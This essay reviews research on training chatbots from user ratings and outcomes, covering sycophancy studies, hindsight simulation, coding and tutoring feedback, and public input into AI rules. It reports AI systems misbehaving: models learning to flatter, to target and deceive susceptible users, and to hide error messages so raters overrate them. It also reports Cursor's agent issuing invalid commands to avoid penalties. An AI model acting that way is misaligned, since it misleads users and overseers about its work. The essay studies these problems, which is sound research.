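Users can protect their own interests only if they notice when an answer works against them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested this with 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student repaired two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. They did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, and they rated both about equally for helpfulness and reliability.

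With only 24 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. But if the ratings really were equal, training on them would not have made the chatbot more sycophantic or corrected the chatbot that was making people fail.

People do rate flattery more highly when the subject is a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026). In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a chatbot that affirmed what they had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half got one that did not affirm it.

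People who talked to the affirming chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that these people rated the quality of the answers 9% higher than the other group did. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

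Nobody outside the conversation could check who had been right in these real conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the support. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and the affirming answers had even larger effects. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. Each participant read only one kind of answer, so the study doesn't show which kind they would have chosen if they had seen both.

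Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in real use. Their Anthropic-led study, *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search conversations with Claude for three kinds of risk. Users might form a false belief from the conversation, leave a moral judgement to Claude, or let Claude make a personal decision or write a personal message that should reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, users asked Claude to write every line of their romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged.

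Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

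The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Users marked the chatbot down only once they could see the harm. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. It was well below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Those conversations often contained regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted.

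This evidence has gaps, because few users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may have unusual conversations. People who feel helped with a painful problem might approve of any sympathetic answer, and the data don't show how they would have rated a more careful one. The same pattern did appear in every subject area, so it can't be explained only by people who discuss relationships rating more generously than people who discuss software.

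They also tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering answers. The model, which Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering ones. It chose disempowering answers about as often as random selection would. Unlike users' thumbs ratings, the broader reward therefore did not favour such answers, but it did not penalise them either.

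### Users who are easier to win over

A model can behave well on average while manipulating a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes models trained on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive these users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

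This follows from how training works. The model learns a separate set of probabilities for each conversation, so if a conversation reveals that the user is susceptible, the model can treat that user differently without reducing its rewards in other conversations. Such behaviour is also hard to find. A developer who reads 100 random conversations would typically see two susceptible users, and has a 13% chance of seeing none.

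The users in this experiment were simulated, and real people may be less predictable or harder to identify. The experiment shows that training on user feedback can produce targeting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, users who welcome manipulation won't give it a thumbs-down, and the other 98% of users never see it.

### Cleaning up the votes

Some user feedback is merely careless. A company can't slip hidden test questions into a user's own conversation, as it can with a paid rater's work. Cai and Li (2025) propose a substitute in *Users as Annotators*. When a chatbot shows a user two answers, one should come from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users will choose the stronger model more often, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. The chance that a given user picks the stronger model is

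1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a half-attentive user picks the stronger model 60% of the time. The method estimates η from each person's record of votes and discards the votes of those who score too low. In Cai and Li's experiments, this filtering improved the models trained on the remaining votes.

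The method needs many votes from each person. A random clicker should pick the stronger model half the time, but after 25 votes luck alone typically moves that share by 10 percentage points, enough to make them look half attentive. The main analysis also assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model at the same known rate, so a careful reader whose unusual needs lead them to prefer the weaker model half the time looks exactly like a random clicker. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem. The method also can't detect attentive users who choose the answer that flatters them, and it will rate them as excellent judges if the stronger model is also the more flattering one.

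To correct the votes, Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer in 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard test, where guessing would score 25%. One trained after the swap scored 46.2%, still less than half, and did no worse on the other parts of the test. The researchers did not train a chatbot with it. The swap also replaced the users' judgement with the developers' on those 1,000 comparisons.

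Shapira and colleagues would correct the reward instead. Their method subtracts points from answers that endorse a false belief, just enough to stop endorsement from rising above its starting level. In the example where 52% of users prefer endorsement, the penalty would be 0.08 points. Of all the models that meet this condition, theirs stays closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. But the method doesn't remove sycophancy that was there at the start. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, which is feasible for a mistake in arithmetic but much harder for a user's account of a quarrel.

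Using an AI judge instead carries its own risk, because the values in its rubric can lead it to reward inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They then trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised these values, and again with rubrics that played them down. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the rubrics emphasised the values. Values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so a developer can avoid the problem by testing each rubric before using it.

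Another option is to let each user's votes affect only the responses that user gets, and only on matters where users can't easily be wrong. In Community Alignment, most people preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% had the opposite preference. By using up to 16 of a person's conversations to adjust for this one preference, they could predict that person's other choices slightly better. A chatbot could then write in paragraphs for people who prefer them without changing the responses other users get.

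Wider personalisation is riskier, although OpenAI offered more of it after the GPT-4o episode. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect in their study. Inappropriate agreement also rose when the models were given an earlier conversation with a user who revealed a lot about themselves, even when that user was a different person. A chatbot that knows the tenant is anxious and hates confrontation might give more suitable advice, or might tell them that doing nothing is fine.

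### The people who don't get a vote

Better filtering of users' votes can't supply the views of people who never use the chatbot. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the other person in each quarrel went without an apology when the chatbot took the user's side. The affirming chatbot was also less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude told users that someone in their lives was "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. The user may give such a reply a thumbs-up, and the person it describes will probably never read it.

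Users' stake in the answer can make the problem worse when a request affects someone else. Someone who asks for help writing a threatening message benefits if the model complies, while the recipient benefits if it refuses. The votes against justified refusals on LMArena are what one would expect when only the person asking can vote. Paid raters don't represent the recipient either, but they have nothing to gain from the threat.

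Meta's experiment shows how a developer can end up relying on paid annotators even when it trains a chatbot to please its users. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the feedback that punished valid refusals, but this barely helped. They left most of it in and relied on a separate safety reward, based on paid annotators' judgements, to restrain the chatbot and protect people other than its users.

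## What changes when feedback waits for the outcome?

A tenant who gives an answer a thumbs-up usually has to guess what it will lead to, just as a paid rater does. Even careful raters guess wrong, and their errors tend to favour some answers over others because the answer itself is often their main evidence about what will happen. An answer that says the landlord will pay makes the rater think payment more likely, whether or not it is. Training then favours answers that raise expectations, even when they don't improve results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

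### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues compare two ways of valuing a conversation. Both use U(s, z), the benefit a person can expect from what they do afterwards. Here s is the true state of the world, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution, and z is the person's state of mind when the conversation ends, which determines what they do next. The two values differ only in where s comes from:

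foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The distribution b represents the person's beliefs about the world after the conversation, and P is a separate simulator's prediction from its own information, w. A chatbot's words change z, so they can raise the foresight value just by changing the person's beliefs. But they can't change P if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input. The conversation still affects the hindsight value, but only through what the person goes on to do.

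Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 point to a customer and an unsuitable one is worth −1. A false answer leaves her 95% sure that a cheap set is suitable, while a true answer leaves her 95% sure that a more expensive one is. The foresight value is 0.90 in both cases (0.95 − 0.05), so she would rate the two answers the same. If the chance of being suitable in the simulator is 10% for the cheap set and 95% for the more expensive one, the hindsight values are −0.80 and 0.90.

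A short wait may not be enough. Liang and colleagues show that after N steps, the measured difference between two ways of behaving can still be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and R is the gap between the best and worst result possible in one step. With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the error could be as large as 9.0 with no wait, 6.6 after three months and 2.5 after a year. These are worst cases, and most television buyers will know within a day. But someone who takes advice about a career could wait a year and still not have seen most of its effects.

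### Work the rater never saw

Raters can also be wrong about what has already happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a model did. For example, ChatGPT users may rate an answer drawn from web pages they haven't read, and an AI agent that installs software may do most of its work where the user can't see it.

In this analysis, the rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief B about the full sequence of events behind it. RLHF then rewards each sequence of events, s, for how good it looks:

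G_obs(s) = average of G(s′), with s′ drawn from B(s′ | o(s))

where G is the true value of a sequence and o(s) is what the rater sees of it.

One example is an assistant that can hide error messages while installing graphics software. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 1 point, a visible failure −1, and a hidden failure −1.2 because the user doesn't know what to repair. Installing with errors visible is then worth 0 points on average, and installing with them hidden is worth −0.1.

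When a concealed attempt fails, the log is blank. Suppose the rater sees a blank log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater then gives the blank log −0.12, so concealment appears to be worth 0.44 on average, more than the open attempt. The open attempt would score higher only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure.

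Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the model scores better by making the rater overestimate its work. The opposite fault is overjustification, where a model gives up something valuable to stop the rater underestimating it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, a model trained to the optimum on the raters' feedback will show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Direct preference optimization has the same problem.

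A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. But if two outcomes always produce the same log, the developer can't tell from the ratings which one is worse. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck.

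Waiting for the outcome helps only if the hidden failure later becomes visible, for instance when the user opens the program and it crashes, and the user connects the crash with the installation.

### Simulating the outcome

Letting people suffer the results of bad advice so that they can rate it would be slow and often unethical. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the results instead, in a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Their main test is an online shop where a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them.

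Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, simulates a customer who asks the chatbot about a feature they need, then buys one of the products or nothing. In ordinary training, the simulated customer then judges which of two shops served them better. In hindsight training, the same model first simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the new television lacks 8K resolution, and only then makes the judgment. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them in both reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization.

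Each result received a utility score. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one case, the customer needed 8K resolution as cheaply as possible. Options A and C had it and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution.

Buying C scores 1,438/1,438, or 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying B scores −1, assuming an unlisted feature counts as missing. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

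After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, Llama 2, the smaller model that played the chatbot, received a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average utility was −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable, and on average they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. When Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, it was less accurate than the larger model, but utility still reached 0.12.

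The training also affected tasks unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot made-up facts, the newer Llama 3 originally scored 57% on question answering. It scored 50% after training on immediate feedback in the shop and 58% after hindsight training. So on this test, hindsight training mostly avoided damage and barely improved on the original model.

### Two hundred shoppers

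Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios, a required feature and one of the two models. They asked it questions, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

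| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, well within what chance would produce with about 100 people per chatbot. A company that collected only those ratings would have thought the chatbots equally good. After people learned the outcome, the ratings differed by more than a point. Immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback.

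The participants didn't try Llama 3 before this training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from immediate feedback making the model worse and how much from hindsight training making it better. The simulated results suggest both contributed, since utility fell during training with the first method and rose with the second.

The people who tested the shopping chatbot did not spend their own money or take a television home. The researchers also trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses, with similar results, but tested those only with simulated customers.

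The ratings used in training came from a language model, too. To check them, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and 95% of its purchasing decisions matched people's. Ten scenarios are too few to show near-perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority in only three quarters of scenarios would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

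It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from waiting. The television's resolution was already fixed when the customer was talking to the chatbot, so a rater with the product table could have caught the false 8K claim immediately. The simulated outcome mainly gave the rater a fact that the chatbot had and the customer didn't. Fact-checking often takes less work than simulation, and the study didn't compare the two. The tenant's case is harder, because nobody can look up in advance how the landlord will respond to a letter.

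Hindsight feedback can miss a chatbot's mistake when the customer sees only part of the outcome. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only A did. The customer bought A, which scores 770/950, or 0.81. The dishwasher was suitable, so a customer who sees only how the purchase turns out has no reason to complain. In a variant called oracle hindsight, the simulated customer learns about all the products before judging, and so would find out about the cheaper one.

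Simulators can also make mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot gains nothing by distorting the outcomes, because its words don't reach the simulator. But it can still steer people towards actions that the simulator overrates. Suppose firm letters recover a deposit 30% of the time and court claims 50%, but the simulator estimates 60% for letters. Training will then favour recommending letters, even though the chatbot hasn't misled anyone about their chances. Such errors are much more likely when the simulator predicts a legal dispute than when it checks a television's resolution.

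### Code that people keep

Some companies can observe real results. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

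0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does better to show nothing when p is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. A paid rater would struggle to supply this feedback, because a suggestion is useful only if it fits what the programmer was about to do.

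Keeping the code is closer to an outcome than pressing a key, which is still a snap judgement. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a similar measure for its coding assistant, Copilot, with 20% more "accepted and retained characters" under a new model.

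The agent also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had issued an invalid command, for instance to read a file. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it wasn't penalized for those failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Both problems came from how Cursor turned users' responses into rewards, not from the users' judgement, and Cursor fixed them.

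Whether a programmer keeps code is an imperfect sign of its quality. They may keep a function with a security hole for years, or delete a sound one because the plan has changed. Cursor's agent currently gets its feedback within an hour, before most security holes and similar faults appear. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, which would make feedback rarer but more informative because users would be judging a finished result.

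### Students who answer correctly

A tutor's approval ratings can be especially misleading, because a student may like being given the answer and learn nothing from it. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, trained a small Llama model to write replies that would lead a student to answer the next question correctly. They scored each possible reply as

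score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r

where y is the predicted chance of a correct answer, r is GPT-4o's mark for teaching quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ, set at 0.5, balances the two. When two replies differed by more than 0.1, the better one became the preferred answer for direct preference optimization.

In one dialogue, a student was calculating the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 per half dozen. GPT-4o's reply gave the profit on half a dozen and told the student to recalculate the total. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 was. Both replies got full marks for teaching, but the student's predicted chance of answering correctly was 59% after GPT-4o's reply and 84% after the trained tutor's. Their combined scores were therefore about 0.80 and 0.92.

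The trained tutor's question may well have been the better next step for a confused student. It was also much easier, and a tutor can keep raising its score on this measure by asking easier questions without teaching any more. The mark for teaching quality should guard against that, but here it didn't distinguish between the replies.

Across the test dialogues, another model predicted that students would answer correctly 65% of the time with the trained tutor, against 49% with GPT-4o. No real students took part, and GPT-3.5 played the students even in the dataset's dialogues. When two people ranked replies by how likely they were to produce a correct answer, their rankings correlated at just 0.06. People may be poor at predicting this outcome, which would be a good reason to wait for it, or the replies may have been about equally likely to produce a correct answer.

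In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose among 20 sets of tutoring instructions, learning from daily use by Dutch high-school students. Many students skipped the exercises after talking to the tutor, so their results were often missing. The researchers therefore trained the system on an AI model's assessment of each conversation, which covered features such as whether the student showed understanding.

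In simulation, the system scored 0.694 on this assessment, compared with 0.647 for the company's existing instructions. In 656 conversations with 359 real students, it scored 0.565 and the existing instructions scored 0.569. The live system had spent less time training in simulation, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company relying on the simulated result would have expected an improvement that didn't appear with real students.

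Better evidence comes from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all students the same chatbot and randomly assigned them to either a fixed sequence of practice problems or one that adapted to each student. The adaptive system estimated each student's progress from their attempts at problems and their conversations with the chatbot, then chose the difficulty of the next problem.

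Among the 770 students the researchers analysed, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. So students' behaviour contained information that could improve their learning. But the exam was used only to test the system and didn't change the chatbot's own answers, so the study doesn't show that training a chatbot on exam results would work.

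Results like these are still uncommon. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, while 34 measured any later result, such as learning or success at a task. They describe a trade-off in training between rewards for each reply, which are easy to learn from but also easy to game, and rewards for delayed results, which are closer to real learning but noisier and often depend on simulated students.

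### The costs of waiting

A coding company can get feedback within an hour, but a tenant's dispute over a deposit may take three months. A developer that produced a new version every five hours would have replaced the model more than 400 times by then. Cursor's method works best when the feedback concerns answers from the model in training, but the tenant's result would concern an answer from a model that nobody uses any more.

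Real results are also noisy. Suppose answer B raises a tenant's chance of recovering the deposit from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 1,560 results for each answer. If one tenant in ten reports back, about 31,000 tenants would have to receive the advice. A reward model can reduce this number by learning from many similar questions, but paid raters could compare the two answers in minutes.

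Even with enough results, the company has to work out what caused them. Tenants with strong evidence may be more likely to go to court, which would make advice to go to court look better than it is. Randomly varying the advice solves this problem, but some people would then get advice that the company may suspect is worse. In a long conversation, it is also hard to tell which of the chatbot's replies affected the outcome.

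Cursor's software runs where programmers edit their code, so it can observe what happens to an edit. Medical advice is much harder to follow up. To learn what happened to the man with blood in his urine, a company would have to ask him months later or see his medical records. Many people would refuse, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. If only one of two replies told people to come back with their test results, the company would also hear from different kinds of patients after each reply.

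A good result doesn't prove that the advice was good. Suppose that 5 of every 100 men with this symptom have a serious disease. Telling all of them to wait a month saves 95 men an unpleasant appointment and delays treatment for 5. If each man later votes for the advice that would have suited him better, waiting gets 95 of the 100 votes. If the company instead counts an avoided appointment as 1 point and a delayed treatment as −100 points, waiting scores 95 − 500 = −405.

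As in the college chatbot example, the votes don't show how badly the minority was hurt. A simulator that shows raters only the most likely outcome has a similar weakness, because they would never see a man who was seriously ill.

The company also decides which outcome to count. Liang and colleagues scored purchases by suitability and price, but a shop might prefer to count sales. The false claim about the cheap television would then count as a success unless the customer returned the television. A tutoring company could count exam marks or months of subscription, and the two measures might favour different tutors.

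Even feedback based on real outcomes can leave out the effects on third parties. A chatbot rewarded whenever a tenant recovers a deposit would get full credit for a successful letter that falsely accused the landlord of theft.

### Guessing what the model will do next

When a company can't wait for the outcome, raters still have to predict it, and sometimes that means predicting the model's own behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but could be fatal for a clumsy one. If raters assume the car will drive perfectly, they will prefer the cliff road and teach a car to take it that can't do so safely. Similarly, advising a tenant to start a court claim may be sensible only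 if the chatbot can also help with the paperwork later.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead raters to give the feedback that produces the best trained model. In practice, raters should usually judge an action by what the model will be capable of after training, without assuming that it will be perfect. If a rater's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained model loses at most

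δ / (1 − γ)

where γ again sets how much later results count. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. The proof assumes that raters are perfectly consistent and that the model learns every preference exactly, so real training could lose more.

A test of the idea used a simulated agent crossing a grid with a goal and cliffs. The agent made some of its moves at random, and the simulated raters held different beliefs about how often this happened. When 50% of moves were random, feedback from a rater who assumed the agent never moved at random led to an average score of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for a rater who knew the true share. At 10%, however, the rater who assumed no random moves produced the better agent, scoring 3.11 against 1.47. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at the other three levels tested.

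People's beliefs about a model affect their ratings. In a study of simulated driving, one group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips, with a faster drive and a more cautious one in each pair. People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving.

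The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, mainly because many failed checks on attention and data quality. They also used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study shows that a short video can shift ratings, but not that the shift would noticeably change a trained model.

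Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limits or showing them its latest behaviour at intervals during training. Even a company that hides its name from raters, as Mercor's clients do, could show them recent examples of its model's output.

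## Can the people affected set the standard?

Judging the letter by whether the tenant is satisfied or recovers the deposit leaves out the landlord who received it. A few developers have asked outsiders for rules as well as ratings, to hear from people like the landlord or from the wider public.

Outsiders can take part in three ways, each giving them more power than the last. They can supply ratings, which the company uses as it sees fit. They can write the principles by which a rater or a model will judge answers. Or they can make decisions that bind the developer. For example, landlords and tenants who supplied ratings might mark one letter as unfair. If they wrote principles, they might draft a rule against accusations that the tenant can't support. They could stop a company from releasing a chatbot that broke the rule only if their decisions were binding.

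Writing principles avoids part of the problem of missing context, because people can judge a general rule without knowing what a particular tenant has already tried. But whoever applies the rule to that tenant still needs to know what the tenant has tried.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles for an experimental chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the steps and the many judgement calls involved in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe the chatbot was the first language model fine-tuned on principles from the public.

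A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools didn't track. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this screen had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers told them in the instructions that the results would become rules for training a chatbot. The researchers also supplied 21 starting statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant.

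The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered out of scope, which left 275 statements. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution would enable the model to do that. The reason is sound, but it shows that participants could say only how the chatbot should answer, not what Anthropic should build.

To choose among the 275, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. A statement's score is

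P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 72% of the smaller one, or about 90% of all participants, scores 0.72. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so only the second statement would be included, even though the first has more support overall.

The researchers based that cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They wanted the two texts to be about equally long so that a training method that worked with one would work with the other. If Anthropic's constitution had been shorter, fewer of the public's ideas would have qualified.

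The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". After merging, each idea counted once, no matter how many people had proposed it, and all the principles had equal weight. The researchers did not settle what should happen when principles conflict. If the tenant asked for a letter accusing the landlord of theft, the model would have to choose between a rule about helping the user and a rule about honesty.

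About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also encouraged good behaviour more often than it banned bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human ratings. So members of the public replaced the people who wrote Anthropic's principles, but not the raters.

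The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. On survey questions about politics, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. Both results fit the public's constitution, which calls for objectivity.

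### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

In 2025 OpenAI asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Participants did not read the Spec and were in effect raters. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and could write their own.

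OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean they agreed with the Spec, because the model had also learned from human preference data and may have relied on it where the Spec was vague. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

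OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt.

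One change they adopted concerned political writing. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor page summarising the announcement, gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed general persuasive content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text, which OpenAI (2025) published in its October version of the Spec, allows political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. The October Spec also includes an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people as unscientific and harmful. It therefore permits at least some of the criticism of pseudoscience on which participants and the ranking model had differed.

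Many participants favoured allowing political content tailored to particular people, but the reviewers turned this down because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. Under the October Spec, the model still refuses to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also prohibit individualised campaign messages, even if a person checks each one. A large share of participants wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

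So OpenAI adopted the political change that clarified an existing rule and refused the request that would have overturned one. The company says it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules. But it overruled participants on tailored persuasion partly to protect third parties, and that reason deserves some weight. Participants ranked the answers to one request at a time, and the study didn't ask them to consider how millions of tailored messages would affect the people receiving them.

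OpenAI published more of the same participants' work in January 2026. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. Each participant had rated six ready-made criteria for a request from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add others. In the full version, a criterion's weight in the score is

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

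A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average therefore counts for 12 points, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 counts for 10. Participants never saw one another's criteria, so they couldn't support someone else's good idea as they could on Polis.

A shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the Islamic context or a warning about the drawbacks for women. OpenAI does not list Senegal among the countries of residence it names, and few women in polygynous marriages there would have met the requirement to read English.

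### Asking the people who know the harm

Other projects start with the people most likely to be hurt. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that marginalised groups can sometimes notice what others miss because they know both the mainstream view and their own. Their example is primatology, where accounts of social hierarchy centred on males until more women entered the field.

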